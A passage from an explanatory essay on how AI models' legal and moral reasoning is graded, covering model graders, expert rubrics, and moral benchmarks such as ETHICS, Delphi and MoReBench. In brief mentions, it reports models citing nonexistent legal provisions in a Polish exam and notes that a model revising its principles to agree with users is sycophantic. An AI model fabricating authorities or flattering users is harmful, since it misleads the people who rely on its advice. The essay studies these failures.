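| Reaches the conclusion its explanation supports, either way | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New total, with the first two criteria | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The new criteria are harder to apply. Anyone can see whether a memo mentions the guard's remark, but only a lawyer can judge whether the explanation is good.

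Some of the professors' answer keys for the Zurich exams in *LEXAM* use a simple notation to show when either conclusion is acceptable. A plus marks a point that students must affirm, a minus marks one they must deny, and both signs together mean that a sound argument in either direction earns the marks. The model graders have instructions to follow these signs. But one sample key calls a point "disputed" and gives only one result. In that question, two people in Switzerland and one in France have signed a contract, and the two in Switzerland fall out. Whether a Swiss statute governs their arbitration clause depends on whether the signatory in France counts as a party. The key uses the Swiss Federal Tribunal's view, which considers only the parties to the proceedings. A student who argued well for the other view might lose marks. A ruling by a country's highest court is a better reason for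 taking a side than a seven-to-three split among lawyers, but the key should make clear whether the question tests knowledge of the court's position or skill in argument.

### Arguing for the side that lost

Another way to keep a contested conclusion out of the rubric is to assign the conclusion and grade only the argument. *COURTREASONER* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) gave AI research tools the facts and legal question from each of 50 American court opinions, along with a side to argue, and had them write the court's reasoning section. One tool, GPT-4o Deep Research, argued for the losing side as well as the winning one. Because the real opinions are online, the researchers also ran versions with a fact deleted, so that a tool could not just copy the court.

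Lawyers and paralegals scored each output from 0 to 4 on whether it cited relevant cases, whether it correctly identified the conditions of the rules in those cases, and whether its arguments were valid. The paper reports that more than 60 per cent of outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53 per cent irrelevant citations. It is unclear which scores count as "invalid". In the printed scores, about 43 per cent of outputs got 2 or less for their arguments, meaning several were invalid or missing. About 86 per cent got less than 4, but a 3 can mean only minor gaps. The reported figure for invalid arguments falls between these two, so it does not show that 60 per cent of outputs were useless.

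GPT-4o Deep Research scored at least 3 for its arguments in 88 per cent of outputs for the winning side and 67 per cent for the losing side. It got full marks in 21 per cent of outputs for the winning side and none for the losing side. Han and colleagues take this as a limit on its ability to reason from the other side. But some of the gap may arise because the losing side often has the weaker case, and a good human advocate might score lower on it too. Removing the most important fact lowered the tool's average score for arguments from 3.08 to 2.65, and removing the least important one lowered it to 2.69. With 15 outputs in each group, that difference is no evidence that the tool could distinguish important facts from unimportant ones.

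The two annotators agreed least often about whether arguments were valid. They gave GPT-4o's ordinary outputs the same score 76 per cent of the time. But 67 per cent of these outputs scored 3, so two people assigning scores at random in the same proportions would agree about 51 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.5.

### Testing the grader

Before relying on a model grader, an evaluator should have the model and several experts grade the same answers independently. The experts' agreement with one another shows how closely the model's grades should be expected to match theirs.

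For *LEXAM*, three lawyers with Swiss law degrees each gave 50 answers a mark out of ten. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70, and any two lawyers typically differed by about two points. The researchers then tested a panel of three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, taking the lowest of the models' marks for each answer. They compared the panel with each lawyer in turn, checking which came closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The panel came closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the lawyer, and the researchers call it a statistically justified replacement for experts.

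This test is fairly easy to do well on, because one person's marks are more erratic than an average. A program that gave every answer 3 out of 10, regardless of its content, did at least as well as the left-out lawyer in about half of the comparisons. It failed the formal test, which requires a statistically significant win, and the panel's 71 per cent is clearly better. Still, beating a single lawyer at predicting the average mark of two others is weak evidence that a grader understands the law.

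A correlation can also be high when the marks are wrong. GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.92 with the lawyers' average on English answers and 0.76 on German ones, but across all 50 answers they were 1.19 points too high. A constant error of this kind does not lower the correlation. Correlation also rises when a sample mixes good answers with terrible ones, which are much easier to tell apart than two competent answers to a hard question. This sample included answers from deliberately weak models.

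The model graders differed most from the lawyers on answers where the lawyers disagreed with one another. Suppose an evaluator has 100 marking decisions, 80 clear and 20 disputed. A grader that matches the majority of experts on 76 of the clear decisions and 10 of the disputed ones agrees with them 86 per cent of the time overall. But it does no better than a coin toss on the disputed decisions, which may be the ones the office wanted a lawyer for.

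The choice of grader and the rule for combining marks can also change the published result. GPT-4o ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5, by 82 to 78, while the other two graders ranked GPT-5 first. All three scored GPT-5 between 76 and 78, but its official score is 70 because the panel uses the lowest mark on each answer.

### Three failed papers that a model passed

The clearest failure of a model grader comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the Chamber have two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must avoid fundamental errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) submitted judgments written by three models to the official examining committee and to GPT-4o, which also received the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

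| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total, GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30), GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Language (out of 10), committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language (out of 10), GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-4o nearly agreed with the committee about the language of the two larger models' papers but disagreed almost completely about the law. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professionally drafted, and the committee members admitted that they too had found the papers convincing at first. On closer reading, they found that GPT-4.1 had misidentified the legal issue and cited rulings that had little to do with the case. Claude's judgment relied on provisions that do not exist. Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70 per cent on the exam's multiple-choice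 questions, but its judgment earned 8 points.

The correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, which would be a good result in many validation studies. With only three papers it means little, but the example shows that a grader can rank papers roughly correctly and still pass every one that should fail.

GPT-4o, now an old model, was the only model used as a grader. The committee also seems to have known that it was marking answers written by models, which may have made it stricter. But strictness can't explain the marks for legal provisions, since anyone with the statute could have seen that some of Claude's citations were false. A newer grader that looked up each provision would probably have caught them, but it is less certain to have noticed that GPT-4.1 answered the wrong question.

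*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 250 real questions from a Facebook legal advice group. Three lawyers in Bangladesh rated GPT-4.1 Mini's answers significantly better than the other models' answers, but a model grader's ratings showed no difference.

A grader can even do well on one version of a task and fail on another. Han and colleagues asked several models to apply their rubric to GPT-4o's outputs. Claude 3.7's marks for argument validity correlated with the annotators' marks at 0.81 when GPT-4o argued for the losing side, but at zero when it argued for the winning side. Most of the winning-side outputs had the same score, which left little variation for a grader to track. Still, an evaluator who had validated Claude only on the losing-side outputs would have trusted it too much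 on the winning-side ones.

### Which passages justify a judgment?

Namazov and colleagues tested a narrower kind of reasoning. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For ten cases, they then used two automatic techniques to pick out the passages that had most influenced its predictions. A legal expert who knew that the court had found a violation also chose passages from these cases. A second expert read only the selected passages and decided whether, together, they supported a finding of violation and were enough to establish one.

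The second expert rejected most of the automatic selections. Nine of the ten sets failed on both counts for one technique, and seven did for the other. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long stretches, which the researchers found far more sufficient. So the disagreement in the paper's title is mainly between lawyers and the techniques. The technique with seven failures had scored best on the researchers' automatic measures, which track how much a passage affects the classifier's confidence, and a passage can affect that without being a legal reason for the prediction.

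Lawyers did disagree with one another during training, when they judged individual passages from five other cases. The team had already refined its instructions on twelve pilot cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does but allows more than two raters, was 0.73 for one technique's passages and 0.53 for the other's.

The researchers then tested whether three open models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, could reproduce the second expert's verdicts. The models' kappas with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and with only 30 sets of passages, the best could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models are old, and none was a leading model. When the researchers gave them examples with polished explanations, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on whether the passages were sufficient, but only about 0.2 with the expert. High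 agreement within a panel of model graders is therefore not enough to show that their grades are accurate.

### Rubrics written by practising lawyers

Newer tests use rubrics on a much larger scale. *PRBench* (2026) covers law and finance, with more than 1,100 tasks and 19,000 criteria, or about 17 per task. According to Scale AI's *PRBench Legal*, the questions come from 182 experts in the two fields, and other experts independently checked the rubrics. Scale AI reports that when the test came out in late 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.50 on the legal tasks, and the best score on the hardest of them was 0.37. Models often reached a conclusion through incomplete reasoning or without showing how they got there. GPT-5 Pro has had several successors, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

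Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Models receive the files of a client matter and must produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers divided real matters into tasks that a partner might give a junior colleague and wrote criteria for what the partner or client would check. The test has grown to 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria. ClawdBytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes one task in which 57 criteria cover nine legal issues planted in the documents of a company sale. A model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the deal.

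This is a good rule for work that a client will rely on, but it magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a memo meets all 57 criteria and the grader marks each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the grader's errors are independent, the memo passes only 56 per cent of the time. Raising the grader's accuracy to 99.9 per cent raises the pass rate to 94 per cent. If even one criterion takes one side of a contested point, every memo that defends the other side fails. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, also passes a task only if the model meets every criterion, so some of the failures it reports could be the grader's errors rather than the model's.

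The scores also depend on who runs the test. Vals AI uses its own improved version of the test on a different set of tasks and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. In *CS224R Final Writeup*, a student project at Stanford, giving the same model better instructions and surrounding software raised the share of criteria it met from 40 to 69 per cent. The project also replaced the grader Harvey recommends, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a cheaper model. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the grader and the surrounding software as well as the model.

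### Dividing the work

Much of the marking needs no expert. A program can and should check whether a cited case or section exists, given what happened in Poland. A validated model grader can check whether a memo states the exclusion rule or names the right test, because the answer is in the text. Lawyers should mark whether an argument is valid and whether the facts meet a standard such as reasonable grounds. The evidence for model graders is weakest on those criteria, and disagreement among the lawyers is part of the result.

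The only affordable way to grade a large test is to have a model mark every answer and lawyers mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks. Suppose the model passes 800 of 1,000 memos. In a random sample of 100, lawyers fail 18 that it passed and pass 3 that it failed. The model's pass rate is therefore about 15 points too high, and the best estimate is 65 per cent, give or take 8 or 9 points. Lawyers can also review the memos on which several model graders disagree, but this can't replace the random sample, because it would have flagged very few of the mistakes that Mixtral and Gemma shared.

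An average pass rate hides disagreement between the lawyers. Imagine that two lawyers mark 100 memos by each of two models. For model A, both lawyers pass 64 memos, and one of them passes another 18 because she accepts searches based on weaker suspicion. For model B, both pass 70, and the same lawyer passes another 4. Model A has the higher average pass rate, 73 per cent against 72. But an office that wants memos most lawyers would accept should choose model B, and it could only know that if the evaluator published how many memos were passed by both lawyers, by one and by neither.

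## How are moral judgements evaluated?

If a prosecutor asks a model whether it would be wrong to charge the woman over a $60 bottle of perfume, most of the lawyer's rubric does not apply. A memo could lose marks for misstating the exclusion rule because the law had settled that rule, but nobody has similar authority to settle the moral question.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's judgements how to weigh four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy. The program could only approximate that ethicist's advice, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

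Moral theories also conflict. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) illustrates this with two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push somebody off a footbridge into its path. Some forms of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being, recommend acting in both cases. Kantian ethics forbids at least the push, because pushing someone treats them merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push. LaCroix and Luccioni object to scoring models on such dilemmas because philosophers design them to expose conflicts between principles, not to have a right answer.

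### Tests against majority opinion

The first large tests left out dilemmas. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

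The best model tested averaged 71.0 per cent, and 47.9 per cent on a harder version of the test. These scores understate its accuracy on single items, because some tasks gave credit only when the model got every item in a related group right. On the justice task, guessing would score 6.3 per cent, the chance of getting four two-choice items right. The model scored 59.9 per cent on that task, which is what it would get by judging 88 per cent of single items correctly if its errors were independent.

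In the task labelled "utilitarianism", models only had to pick the more pleasant of two events, such as learning of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday or on a wedding day. A model could answer every such question correctly without being able to judge whether it is right to harm one person to help five.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories that had divided Reddit users. Given one divisive story and one clear one, the best model was less certain about the divisive one only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This small test is the part of ETHICS most relevant to hard questions. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS, still excludes examples on which raters were split.

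*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements that answered questions directly. It classified killing a bear as wrong, doing so to save a child as acceptable, and doing so to please a child as wrong. On new examples, Delphi predicted people's judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues presented it as a description of what people think, not as a guide to what is right.

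Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that a program that answers "it's wrong" is telling people what they ought to do, whatever its makers call it. They also noted that the annotators behind the source data were mostly white and American, and that some of the judgements were not moral ones. For example, Delphi classed drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, though it is unwise rather than immoral. Their most fundamental objection is that averaging opinions leaves out the debate through which people change their moral views.

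Delphi could have met the first objection by answering "most American raters would call this wrong". Rewording its answers would not meet the last objection, because its score of 92.8 per cent measures how well it predicts its raters' judgements. A model with better moral judgement than the raters would score lower.

A model can predict people's moral judgements less accurately than a strong correlation suggests. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT-4o's and an older model's ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions higher and bad actions lower than people did.

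### People's ratings of moral advice

Evaluators can also ask people which moral reasoning they find better, without using an answer key. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 68 philosophy students explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and picked the best explanation of each act. They paired these with GPT-4's first responses to the same questions. They then showed the ten pairs to 286 American adults, who did not know that a computer had written any of the explanations.

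For each pair of responses, the participants chose the better one on ten qualities or stated no preference. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in 2.1 more pairs than with the student. Without any ties, that would mean agreeing with GPT-4 in about six pairs and with the student in about four. GPT-4 led by 3.0 pairs on intelligence and 1.2 on virtue, but did not lead on compassion.

The acts included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations of verdicts they already accepted. The result is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would reach a good verdict on a hard question.

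Aharoni and colleagues took some steps to reduce the influence of style. GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', so they told it to use at most 600 characters. They also corrected grammar in both sets of answers, cut phrases such as "In my opinion", and varied the line spacing to disguise differences in length. They chose not to match lengths exactly, because they wanted answers like those people normally get. GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

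Only seven participants had suspected a computer beforehand, but once they knew that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot, 80 per cent of participants identified it more than half the time. About 70 per cent mentioned length as a clue, and as many mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference for the chatbot's answers to style. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style may have contributed, but add that it is hard to separate from content because people infer meaning partly from word choice.

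In the first study in Dillion, Mondal and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), 501 people rated moral explanations by a GPT model slightly above those of ordinary Americans. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced. These ratings measure perceived expertise, since the raters had no independent way to check which advice was morally correct.

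Terwiesch and Meincke (2023, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*) dealt with style more directly in an earlier experiment with the same column. They gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing and told it to match his length and paragraphs. Its answers averaged 323 words, compared with 343 for his. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 18 ethics experts, most of them academics, and they judged advice on 20 dilemmas without knowing who had written it. The online raters preferred the model's advice 59.6 per cent of the time, according to Penn Today, while experienced professionals found neither source clearly more useful.

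Length therefore can't be the whole explanation for the public's preference. But the example of Appiah's writing may have shown the model how he weighs a problem as well as how he phrases it. Eighteen experts are also too few to rule out a moderate preference either way. The public's preference may not be general. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a series of experiments on justifications written by people and by models, participants did not agree more with one than the other overall.

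Ratings of single answers also miss faults that appear only across answers. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and, unlike people, were biased towards one of the words "yes" and "no". As in the insurance disputes, a model with a bias towards one word can contradict itself when the question is reversed, for example by advising against reporting a friend and also against keeping quiet. Both answers may be thoughtful and well written, so a rater who saw only one would have no reason to mark it down.

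### Grading moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) grades a model's moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it has to act on its own. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

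A short rubric for the perfume question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that a conviction could cost the woman her job | +3 |
| Notes the shop's interest in deterring theft | +2 |
| Explains how to weigh the harm to her against deterrence | +3 |
| Recommends misleading the court | −3 |

An answer that mentions only her job and the shop satisfies 8 of the 11 points and scores 73. A blank answer would score 27, because it does not recommend misleading anyone. Only the third criterion distinguishes reasoning from listing considerations. In *MoReBench*, 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying considerations and 24 per cent concern explaining how they fit together.

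On average, the 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, 53 per cent of those on identifying considerations and 48 per cent of those on integrating them. Chiu and colleagues single out integration as a weakness, though its score is only five points below the score for identification. The models they tested date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which have had several successors. The available evidence on newer models is mostly about stability. For example, GPT-5.5's verdicts were nearly unchanged when scenarios were reworded, as described earlier.

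To check that the rubrics did not favour one verdict, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, an insignificant difference. But the researchers had assigned the first set's conclusions at random, so this comparison could easily miss a bias. If every rubric favoured the more lenient option by 0.2, the averages would still match, because each set would contain about as many lenient arguments as strict ones. A better check would collect several arguments for each side of a case and compare them within that case.

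Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a score corrected for length. This is the model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters in its answers. A model that averages 60 points in 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that averages 25 points in 500 characters rises to 50. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this rewards brief answers that satisfy the rubric without showing their reasoning. Their more general objection is that a model can earn points for listing considerations it never uses, or lose points for weighing a consideration without mentioning it.

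The second problem may explain why, without the length correction, the largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families compared. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the text a model produces before its final answer, or a summary of that text where the developer hides the original. They suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, the uncorrected score partly measures how much a model writes.

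### Applying a theory

Kierans and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are often confused in moral tests. One is to predict how a given population's judgements will divide on a question. The other is to derive a judgement from a moral theory's principles, with a valid justification. A model can be good at either and bad at the other. For example, a questionnaire might show that a model's answers give weight to harm, but moral theories treat harm differently. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.

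In the second task, an evaluator can mark an answer wrong without deciding which theory is true. If a model ignores the shop's losses when applying act utilitarianism, it has misapplied the theory. Chiu and colleagues included a test of this kind, with 30 scenarios for each of five theories. Models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 per cent on act utilitarianism, but 58.0 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 per cent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Each theory had its own rubrics, so the lower scores could be due to stricter criteria rather than weaker understanding.

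### Testing moral competence

If a model's training data covers most of the internet, it probably includes the trolley problem and thousands of comments on it. The model could therefore repeat a good philosopher's argument without being able to apply it to other cases. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers call this the facsimile problem. They propose tests of moral competence, which co-author Joshua May described in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026) as producing appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that produces appropriate answers for any other reason shows only moral performance.

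Their first remedy is to write scenarios that a model is unlikely to have seen and that are likely to trigger a familiar but inappropriate response. One scenario involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The second remedy is to vary the details of a scenario. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that just repeats a general condemnation of lying will misjudge the surprise party case. The evaluator also changes the question format, because researchers have found that models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

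Varying the facts of a case shows which ones affect a model's verdict better than a rubric can, because a rubric only checks which facts the answer mentions. For the perfume question, a model might write at length about the woman's clean record. If it recommends prosecution just as often when she has ten previous convictions as when she has none, her record probably had little effect on its verdict.

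The evaluator still has to decide which details are relevant, and moral theories differ on some of them. Whether prosecuting the woman would deter other shoplifters matters much more to a utilitarian than to someone who thinks punishment should depend only on what she deserves. The method is most convincing for details that nearly every theory treats alike, such as the day of the week. For other details, the evaluator could specify a theory first, as Kierans and colleagues suggest.

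*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that most test scenarios highlight the morally relevant details, and that few test whether a model notices when it needs more information. A real prosecutor's file might bury the woman's childcare duties in a list of addresses and dates, or leave them out. A competent adviser would find them in the first case and ask about her circumstances in the second.

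Haas and colleagues have published a plan but no results. They accept that no test will remove differences between cultures, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for each culture. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but most of the tests that could show whether they have it do not yet exist.

### What would count as improvement?

Suppose an older model's answer was that the woman should be charged, and a newer model's answer is that charging her would be wrong. Whether this is progress depends partly on what makes a moral judgement correct.

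A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, the newer model may have moved closer to the truth even if 62 per cent of the public would charge her. But nobody can check moral facts directly, so a realist has to rely on indirect evidence, such as correct answers in cases where the answer is not in serious doubt and arguments that survive criticism.

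LaCroix and Luccioni argue that any benchmark for ethics depends on the assumptions that moral realism is true and that we have access to the moral facts. This is a fair criticism of tests presented as measures of how ethical a model is, but it does not apply to tests with a stated standard, such as the opinions of American adults or the principles of act utilitarianism. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix considers the reply that, if there are no moral facts, data on human opinion are the best benchmark available. He grants this but objects that researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics.

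Someone who follows John Rawls would look for reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues explain that a person does this by working "from both ends", sometimes changing a principle to fit a firm moral judgement and sometimes giving up a judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle. Delphi worked from only one end, because it learned from judgements and had no principles to correct them with.

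An evaluator could test a model's moral reasoning by asking it for a principle and then presenting a difficult case. Suppose the model says that nobody should face charges for a first theft below $100. The evaluator describes a carer whose first theft is $60 from a patient with dementia, and the model says that the carer should be charged. To be consistent, the model must either add a justified exception to its principle, perhaps for abuse of trust, or change its judgement about the carer. The evaluator should also try a poor counterexample, because a model that revises its principle after every objection is only agreeing with its user.

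At least some older models fell short of equilibrium. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Nunes and colleagues (2024) in which models answered one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed conflicted with their judgements of the violations. A closer fit would be an improvement, but it wouldn't be enough, because a bigot's principles and judgements can also be consistent with each other.

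A relativist holds that a moral judgement is correct only relative to the standards of some group. The evaluator then has to name the group, and a good match with its considered views is direct evidence of correctness. The nationality of the experts who wrote the *MoReBench* criteria therefore matters a great deal to a relativist, and 83 per cent of them came from the United States, Britain or Canada. The usual objection is that relativism makes every moral reformer wrong until the majority agrees with them. A relativist can reply that reformers often appeal to standards their society already accepts but applies inconsistently.

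The three views would read the same findings differently:

| Finding about the newer model | Realist | Reflective equilibrium | Relativist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches public opinion more often | Weak evidence, unless the public is reliable on such questions | Weak evidence, unless people have thought their opinions through | Strong evidence, if this is the right public |
| Its principles and verdicts conflict less | Some evidence, though consistent views can be false | The main evidence | Evidence only if the result fits the group's standards |
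| It rejects the majority view with a strong argument | Possibly a discovery | Progress, if the argument starts from well-considered judgements | An error, unless the argument rests on the group's own standards |

All three could agree on some faults. If the model claims that a conviction would not affect the woman's job, but her employer dismisses anyone with a criminal record, its advice is based on a false belief. An evaluator can correct that belief and see whether the verdict changes, without first deciding what makes a verdict right.
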